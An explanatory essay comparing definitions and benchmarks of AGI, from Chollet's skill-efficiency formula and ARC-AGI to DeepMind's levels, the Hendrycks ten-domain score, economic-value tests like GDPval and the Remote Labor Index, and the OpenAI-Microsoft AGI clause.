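In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the engineer and AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance. He holds that developers can obtain a high score on a known task without any intelligence in the machine, for example by building in the solution, as Deep Blue's engineers did. In that case Chollet, like Voss and Jovanović, credits the intelligence to the engineers, and he considers the finished program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

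Developers can also increase a program's skill by giving it more practice. Chollet describes a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a suitable move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. With enough stored situations, it can master any game for which its developers can generate unlimited data. But it handles unfamiliar situations no better after a billion examples than after a thousand, because that ability depends entirely on its fixed rule for judging similarity.

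Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Each task contributes roughly this much:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

**Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contained before training. **Experience** is the amount of relevant, new information it received while learning. **Generalisation difficulty** measures, from 0 to 1, how much of a good solution is found in neither the initial system nor the simplest program that fits the training examples. If that program already works on the real task, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. The full measure averages over a chosen scope of tasks and over the different courses of training the system might go through.

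Suppose two hypothetical systems reach the same skill at the same task, so a test of final skill would rate them equal. For both, value and skill are 1, generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and priors are 0.1. The system that needs experience of 0.2 scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, while the one that needs 0.5 scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1.

Chollet's idea of generalisation difficulty conflicts with Occam's razor, because the shortest program that fits past examples may discard information needed for future ones. In his example, a program learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but this rule gets the next point wrong, since −0.1 is also "true". A longer program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right.

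Chollet's measure has the odd consequence that a system that can do a task well from the start scores poorly on it, because there is nothing left for the system to generalise. By the same reasoning, a surgeon shows little intelligence in an operation that has become routine. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises the milder objection that efficient learning is certainly a sign of intelligence but probably not all that people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one, and he agrees that people who only want a machine to play chess can reasonably judge it by how well it plays.

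### Whose tasks count

Legg and Hutter wanted a scale free of human bias. Chollet thinks that no such scale makes sense, and compares general intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, and bodies that evolved for the savanna can climb Mount Everest, but fitness would not help anyone on the surface of Venus. Minds have similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a computer that follows one of the simplest possible rules and always goes to the farthest point next.

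He therefore restricts the measure to tasks that matter to people, and calls AGI in any absolute sense a "conceptually unsound" goal. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that something cannot be general only in a limited sense, and classify his definition as inconsistent. Their objection is to the word "general" and does not affect how the formula works.

Both formulas depend on a judgement of which tasks matter. Legg and Hutter's judgement is implicit in their choice of reference machine, while Chollet writes a value for each task into the formula and says the choice is subjective. This is an advantage because it makes his choice easier to dispute. But since he too measures information by the length of the shortest program, his formula also needs a reference machine, and nobody can compute it exactly.

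Psychologists treat general intelligence as a pattern of correlation, in which people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. This approach avoids weighting tasks by value. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in the scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 60% in typical studies of people. On a set of four benchmarks, the share explained by a single factor fell from 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64% for models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models specialised in reasoning.

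The last of these figures is based on four models. Krakauer points out that the early figures may also be high because later models were better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which alone would make the scores rise together. Even a well-founded correlation would describe a population of models and could not show whether any one of them was AGI.

### Intelligence under scarcity

In 1995, Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition that Legg and Hutter quote. Such an agent has to act before it knows enough and has finished thinking, and then adjust. AIXI ranks highest on Legg and Hutter's scale, but it does not fit Wang's definition because its computing power is unlimited.

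Legg and Hutter consider the clause about limited resources in Wang's definition either superfluous or wrong. If every real machine has limited resources, the clause excludes nothing. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines that used it were intelligent. They add that people would not think a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. The rat example is a good objection to definitions that divide ability by brain size, but Wang's does not do this. The powerful computer is a harder case for him. However, a machine that merely tried every possibility would never have to decide what is worth thinking about, and many would see that decision as central to intelligence.

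Chollet takes a position between the two. His formula penalizes a system for the information it uses but not for computation, although he lists computation, time, energy and risk as factors that others may want to add. Without those additions, a program that tried billions of possible rules could score very well if it needed few examples.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published a test along with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has at most three attempts to draw the second from scratch, with every cell correct. In one task, a diagonal line rebounds when it meets a red obstacle. In another, the answer is the object that appears most often.

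The puzzles involve no language or school knowledge. They assume only basic notions of objects, goals, small numbers and geometry, which some developmental psychologists believe people are born with. Chollet did not use a program to generate most of the tasks, because a solver that worked out how the program worked could have solved all the puzzles at once. There were 400 tasks for training and 600 for evaluation, and he kept 200 of the evaluation tasks private so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for them.

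His human baseline was limited. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task, and he reported that a typical person could solve most of them without practice. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but it doesn't establish what an average adult would score.

An ARC score is the fraction of tasks solved. Chollet did not divide it by priors and experience because he relied on the design of the test to hold those roughly equal. He stipulated that nobody should use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes. Language models have far more, and companies can also train them on puzzles in the same style. A high score from such a model is good evidence that it can solve unfamiliar puzzles of this kind, but little evidence of how efficiently it acquired the ability.

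*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related concern that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. To answer this, researchers would have to show that success on the test correlates with success on a range of real tasks, which Chollet himself requires of a good benchmark.

Today's models can solve nearly all of the original puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, according to its post *Claude Opus 5*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98% at $0.52 per task. That cost covers the computation that Chollet's formula leaves out.

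ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the grids and made the puzzles harder. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with interactive environments in which a player must learn what to do by acting. The foundation reports that people can solve all of them. The best AI score at release was about 0.5%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, reported in the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which does not favour any company's models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. Context is the material available to a model at a given moment. In a long game, the record of earlier moves can become too long to fit, so the harness has to drop or condense something, and a poor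 choice can make the model lose what it has learned about the game.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing Astra with other models. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test. Some people went further and called Astra AGI, but the foundation says it is not making that claim.

The lower score is more useful for choosing between models, because it comes from a harness that other models can also use. The higher score measures what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software. In Chollet's terms, how to interpret the extra 37 points depends on how general that software is. If it helps with any long task, it is reasonable to count it as part of the system. If OpenAI's engineers had tuned it to these environments, they would deserve some of the credit for the 99.9%.

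## Definitions by comparison with human abilities

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people instead of scoring it by a formula. The comparison requires choosing which people to compare it with, which abilities to include and how to combine the results into one verdict. A group led from Google DeepMind and another led from the Center for AI Safety have each worked out a detailed method, and they differ on nearly all of these choices.

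### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions for Google DeepMind. They proposed levels of AGI, modelled on the standard levels of driving automation, rather than a single threshold. They rate a system's performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, separately from its generality. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

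| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not graded | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
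| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A system at the 50th percentile does at least as well as half of the comparison group. From level 2 upwards, that group contains only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of literate adults. This makes the standard higher than it sounds. A system at the 50th percentile in contract law, Portuguese translation and tax accounting would match a middling professional in each field, which hardly anyone could do. Yet Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI" the best match for many earlier definitions, including Legg's, which requires a system to do only the cognitive tasks that people can typically do.

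It is also unclear how many tasks must reach the threshold. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats the level as a minimum across all tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, take it to cover most tasks. Clerk, the invented office system, matched or beat the median office worker in eight of ten groups of desk tasks. It would be Competent on those tasks if most groups had to reach the threshold, but not if all ten did. Morris and colleagues say that an unambiguous classification needs a standard set of tasks, which they left for later work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the choice of those tasks and any revision of the levels remain tied to DeepMind, which also develops models that would be classified.

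Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid allows only two degrees of generality, so a system that has mastered twenty kinds of task could share a column with one that has mastered two thousand. They propose five degrees, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy, or how much a system does without human direction, on a separate scale that describes how people use the system. A hospital might let a very able system only suggest diagnoses, without lowering the system's level. The top of the autonomy scale is "AI as an Agent", a fully autonomous system. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic noted in his newsletter, Import AI (2023), that the most serious risks arise at this level, such as misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and concentration of power. Morris and colleagues keep the scales separate because they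 define AGI throughout by what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work. If the definition required a system to be in use, a law against using it would stop it from being AGI.

### A well-educated adult in ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) provides a definition that comes with a score. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The comparison is with one such adult, not the combined knowledge of all of them, and it leaves out physical skills.

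"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many different tests to large numbers of people and using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list in order, at the bottom. These combine into broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning, in the middle layer, and general intelligence is at the top.

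Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities to machines and gave each one 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and working out what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and adapting to feedback. They described tasks for each ability, adapting many from tests for people, and graded two OpenAI models.

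| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
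| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
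| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Both models scored zero on memory storage and on avoiding invented facts, which was worth 4 points.

These scores are for models that OpenAI has since replaced. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which do not indicate how newer models would do. Other people can grade a newer model themselves, because the definition describes tasks rather than setting fixed questions. This means that developers cannot make a model pass simply by training it on the right questions, but also that two graders may give the same model different totals.

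Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, from calculus to musical judgement. That is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests, and many university graduates would fall short of it. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, would have lost at least the 20 points for seeing and hearing, although Voss and Jovanović chose her as a model of general intelligence without full use of the senses.

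### Jagged profiles

GPT-5's scores form a jagged profile, with very high ability in some areas and marked weakness in others. Hendrycks and colleagues find models strongest where they can draw on vast training data, as in general knowledge, writing and mathematics. Models are weaker at storing new memories. They do not continue learning after training, so training them on more text does not help them remember what a user told them yesterday.

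Developers can hide such a gap by compensating with one of the model's strengths, a practice Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". A model that stores nothing can still answer questions about a large program if someone pastes the whole program into its context each time, and a search tool can supply facts that the model recalls unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge how close AGI is.

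An office worker with a poor memory also keeps notes, and nobody calls that an illusion. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rereading everything takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Those limits are practical, and better software might overcome them. One could test this by teaching a system a firm's procedures in its first week and checking whether it still applies them correctly in the third, using its notes.

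### How the choice of average decides the result

When scores from ten domains are added up, a high score in one can offset failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and still be badly impaired by amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total. They also accept that equal weighting is only one reasonable choice. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%.

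Changing the kind of average makes a larger difference. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean. For scores s₁ to sₙ in n domains, it is:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The number p sets how far high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. At p = 0, it would divide by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches as p nears 0, which is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, in which high scores make up for low ones even less.

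| Scores | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two domains: 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Two domains: 80 and 20 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 32 |
| Two domains: 100 and 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, ten domains | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, ten domains | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 |

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero because the scores are multiplied together. With a negative p, the formula averages reciprocals such as 1/s. As a score approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and the final result approaches zero. When one domain scores zero, the other domains can raise the result above zero only if p is positive.

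Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 rather than picking one. This coherence-based score is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give, but the difference hardly matters here.

The 24% coherence score depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero in memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0%. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces every zero with a millionth of the full score, to keep the calculation from breaking down. Using a hundredth instead, a difference too small for any memory test to detect, would raise the geometric mean to 39% and the coherence score to about 36%.

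Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% in memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would rise by three points, to 61%, while his coherence score would more than double, to about 55%. He regards this sensitivity to the weakest ability as a merit. He also argues that GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is closer than its ordinary average of 58% to its results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which are about 10% or 18% depending on the version. But a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are different quantities, and the designers of a puzzle test can lower everyone's percentage by choosing harder puzzles.

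His strict averaging can also be applied within each domain, with no natural place to stop. When he does this with the geometric mean, GPT-5's hearing score falls from 60% to nearly zero, because the model scored zero for rhythm and musical judgement. A person with no sense of rhythm would also score nearly zero for hearing. Losing the ability to form memories does far more damage to most work than losing a sense of rhythm, but the generalised mean treats both zeros alike. Deciding which weaknesses disqualify a system requires evidence about how much each one limits everything else, which no choice of p can provide.

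### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues) proposed a new set of tests from Google DeepMind. Its co-authors included Morris and Legg, who had worked on the levels. The paper described existing efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, as too narrow in coverage and too weak in their comparisons with people.

Their taxonomy has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting distraction. Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties that draw on several of these. Knowledge and mathematics have no separate category, and factual knowledge falls under memory. They would measure speed separately because it depends partly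 on hardware and network connections. Under this taxonomy, GPT-5 would not lose the 7 points that Hendrycks and colleagues deducted for speed.

The evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private and varied in format and difficulty, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms in each faculty. This produces a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of uncertainty.

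Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median in all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real situations, though they set no pass mark. Being above the median in all ten is a higher standard than being an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities are positively correlated, so such people are more common than that. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, only one person in eleven would meet the standard.

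The paper presents three invented profiles and no results for real systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academic researchers to fill them. Nobody can complete the first stage for these four of the ten faculties until those tests exist.

### The general factor in people and machines

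Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated, so an employer can use a short test to learn something about abilities it does not measure. If machines' scores were correlated in the same way, good scores on a few benchmarks would be evidence of general ability.

Krakauer found that a single factor accounts for 90% of the variation in 39 language models' scores on five benchmarks. On eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs had positive correlations, averaging 0.82. To check whether this only reflected progress over time, Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose with release date and removed that trend. A single factor still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation, which means that some models are better than others of the same age at all five tests.

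A general factor in models' test scores may have quite a different cause from the one in people. Psychologists disagree about whether the human factor is a real capacity, as Spearman thought, or a summary of many overlapping processes. Models complicate the question further because their developers train them on much the same text, build each model to improve on the last and aim at the same well-known benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that link models' abilities closely to the amount of computation used in training. The factor in models could therefore largely reflect how much companies spent on training.

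After removing the general factor, Krakauer also found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, and he infers that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. Most of that effect may come from the method. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. His grouping of benchmarks is more informative. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

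This is consistent with GPT-5's jagged profile. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, science and code, areas that developers have worked hard to improve. They do not test whether a model can remember what happened last week or keep a beat. If every model scores zero on a task, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with scores on other tasks. A strong general factor can therefore coexist with a complete inability that all models share. A high score on familiar benchmarks is evidence that a model will do well on similar benchmarks, but not that it can do the other things people can do.

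### What a human test measures in a machine

Passing a human test may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. When someone repeats a long list of digits backwards, a psychologist learns something about their working memory, which they also use to follow an argument. A ten-line program can reverse the same list but can't follow an argument. Similarly, a student who does well on a law exam has probably understood the law, while a model may have seen the answers in training.

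Hendrycks and colleagues address the second worry by telling graders to reword questions or replace them with similar ones. They also test many narrow abilities separately, so that a model is less able to pass by using one ability to make up for another. Burnell and colleagues want private tests in several formats, and they treat a score as less certain when the test doesn't isolate the ability it is meant to measure.

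These precautions make it harder to pass by memorising answers, but they help less with the reversed list, where the machine does what the test asks and the doubt is whether this shows anything more. Morris and colleagues would reply that AGI is about what a system can do, not how it does it, and that testers should choose realistic tasks that people value. This reply is convincing when the test is the job itself. If a system drafts sound contracts for a year, it hardly matters whether it thinks like a lawyer. The reply is less convincing for a test of digit memory, because few people value that skill for its own sake.

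Tools raise the same problem. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But when a system looks up a historical date online, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They suggest giving human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but still doesn't measure memory.

Psychologists have checked whether people's test scores predict their performance at school and work. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to do the equivalent for machines, and that nobody should deploy a system based on its cognitive profile without also testing it on the actual work.

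## Definitions by economic value, and the contract that relied on one

One way to define AGI is by how much paid work a machine could take over, rather than by its mental abilities. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used such a definition since 2018. Its Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition has practical appeal because employers care whether a system can do a job, such as drafting contracts, and not how well it does on a memory test. But nearly every phrase of the definition can be read in more than one way. This ambiguity mattered commercially for several years because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

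### What each phrase leaves open

OpenAI does not specify how much human direction a "highly autonomous" system may receive. Employees take instructions, ask questions and have a manager check their work, so a ban on all supervision would exclude most people too. It is also unclear whether the system must work alone or only be able to. Morris and colleagues avoided this question by rating autonomy separately from ability.

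Read literally, the plural "systems" would let a large collection of specialist programs qualify together, as in Drexler's scheme of AI services, even if none of them could do more than one job. The plural may not have been meant that literally.

The phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify a reference standard or whether cost counts. A system might produce slightly worse accounts than a bookkeeper at a hundredth of the cost. An examiner would prefer the bookkeeper's work, but many customers would buy the system's.

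The phrase "economically valuable" weights work by its market price, so an hour of corporate law counts for many times as much as an hour of elderly care, and cooking or raising children at home counts for nothing because nobody pays for it. "Most" presumably means more than half, but that could mean more than half of all tasks, working hours, wages or occupations.

The Charter's definition also does not specify whether physical work counts. Nurses, builders and drivers do economically valuable work, so a plain reading includes them. On that reading, software without a robot could qualify only if computer work made up more than half of the total. OpenAI's own test of paid work excludes physical tasks, which makes the standard considerably easier to reach.

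### Eighty per cent of the tasks and none of the jobs

Suppose an economy has ten equally paid jobs, each consisting of ten tasks that each take four hours a week. System A can do eight of the tasks in every job, but it can't do the other two, which are calming angry clients and taking responsibility for the result. System B can do every task in six of the jobs and none in the other four.

| What "most" refers to | System A | System B |
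|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 80% | 60% |
| Jobs done unaided | 0% | 60% |
| Pay, if the two tasks A can't do earn 60% of each wage | 40% | 60% |

System A is ahead if one counts tasks, and behind on the other two measures. Its zero for jobs would be little comfort to the workers. In a firm where five people do the same job, the tasks left over take 40 hours a week in total, which is one full-time post. The firm could dismiss four people, or take on five times as much work, without having automated a single job. (This ignores the time someone would spend checking the system's output.)

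"Does 80% of the tasks" can also mean that a system attempts every task and succeeds four times out of five. If the failures are independent, it completes ten tasks without a mistake about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Nobody knows beforehand which tasks will go wrong, so a person has to check all ten.

### How automation changes the prices

Once a machine can do a kind of work cheaply, competition tends to push down the price of that work, so it counts for less in the definition. Suppose buyers spend $60 billion a year on work that a new system can do and $40 billion on work that it can't. At those prices, the system can do 60% of economically valuable work. Then the price of the automated work falls by 90%. Even if buyers order twice as much of it, they now spend only $12 billion on it, and the system's share drops to 23%, so it no longer qualifies as AGI even though it can do the same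 work as before.

The obvious remedy is to fix prices at their level before automation. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) do this in *Remote Labor Index* for a set of past freelance projects, using the price of the human's work on each. They then take the cheapest method that gives an acceptable result for each project and call the percentage fall in total cost "autoflation". If two projects cost $500 each and an AI system can do one of them acceptably for $20, the total falls from $1,000 to $520, an autoflation of 48%.

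A drawback of fixed prices is that they ignore work that did not exist when someone drew up the list. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of people who did arithmetic for a living. After the electronic calculator arrived, they learned other skills, which the calculator could not learn. An AI system with general abilities might be able to learn new skills too, and Mazeika and colleagues expect this of any system that automates all present remote work without having merely learned the test.

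Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied about 2.26 million contracts on the freelance platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), a blog's summary of their working paper, reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models and shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Freelancers' hourly rates became a better predictor of who got hired, while education, experience and ratings became worse predictors. These findings do not establish that the same piece of work got cheaper. However, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects.

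### Two tests of paid work

No test covers everything in the Charter's definition, but the closest is one OpenAI built itself. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within those sectors, these occupations pay the most in total wages among those that consist mainly of digital tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment from a spreadsheet.

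An expert in the occupation grades a model by comparing its work with a professional's, without labels showing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Experts graded a public subset of 220 tasks this way, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. The grading was not fully blind, because the output of xAI's Grok occasionally included the model's name. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

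The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. One project is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

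| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later record | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, by July 2026) |

OpenAI both built GDPval and reported the record score, in *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which covers a newer model, lists no GDPval result in its tables. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ran its own adaptation of the test and rated Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means Sol's work would beat Astra's about 56% of the time.

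The index's rankings can also differ depending on whether projects or dollars are counted. At launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5, but they were worth less in total ($858 against $1,180).

### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. People could therefore cite a credible score whether they thought the model was nearly AGI or nowhere near it.

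The Center for AI Safety later found that models did no worse on the projects that had taken humans longer. Models finished some work that takes people hours, such as coding, in minutes, but still could not do some quick work, such as transcribing music. These results count against the suggestion in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for the research group Epoch AI, that longer projects were part of the explanation.

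Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests instead that GDPval's tasks come with detailed specifications, whereas real freelance briefs leave things out. Patwardhan and colleagues provide some support for this, since they found that models did worse with less context. But Mazeika and colleagues also checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project, so the two tests differ less in this respect than *Brief #1* suggests.

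The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval is mostly research and writing, which language models do well. The index leans towards visual and audio work because evaluators had to inspect the results in a web viewer. At launch, the few successes were mostly in audio editing, image creation, report writing and code for charts. The failures included a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next, and a video that ran 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

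Differences in grading add to the gap. GDPval's experts can prefer a machine's report to a person's even if both are flawed, while the index requires work that a client would accept. One project called for 3D renderings of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator and a malformed 3D model, and graders had to open the model in the right software to see the flaw. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI system as the grader, the system passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. Researchers could test how much the standard matters by grading GDPval's tasks on whether a client would pay for the work.

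Neither test reliably measures progress over time. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems on the index had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI system to criticise drafts, so part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may be due to these changes. On GDPval, about 5% of tasks ask about periods that were in the future when the tasks were written but have since passed. A newer model with web access can therefore look up some of the answers, such as what happened in the energy market in the first half of 2025.

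Perfect scores on both tests would not satisfy the Charter's definition. Both tests leave out physical work and work that depends on talking to other people, and in both, a person has already decided what needs to be done. Brand and Burnham expect that if systems score highly, professionals will spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it. This matches System A, which can do 80% of tasks but no whole job.

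### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. Software developer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces the companies' agreement through their public statements and press reports. OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights would therefore end at AGI, so someone had to decide when AGI had been reached.

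According to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*, documents that leaked in July 2025 showed that OpenAI's board originally had the sole authority to declare AGI. The board would have been interpreting a definition that OpenAI itself had written, and a declaration could have cut Microsoft off from later models and barred it from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI independently.

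Willison also quotes a December 2024 report by the technology publication The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies have not published the contract, so the board's power and the profit threshold are both known only from press accounts of private documents, and it is unclear how one affected the other.

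The threshold makes sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft's rights would lapse only once OpenAI could pay the early investors everything it owed them. But it is a poor test of general intelligence, because a company could earn $100 billion from advertising with quite narrow software, while a machine that could do any job might earn very little if several rivals sold similar machines at cost. The reported wording also refers to the ability to generate profits, so the parties could still have argued over a forecast.

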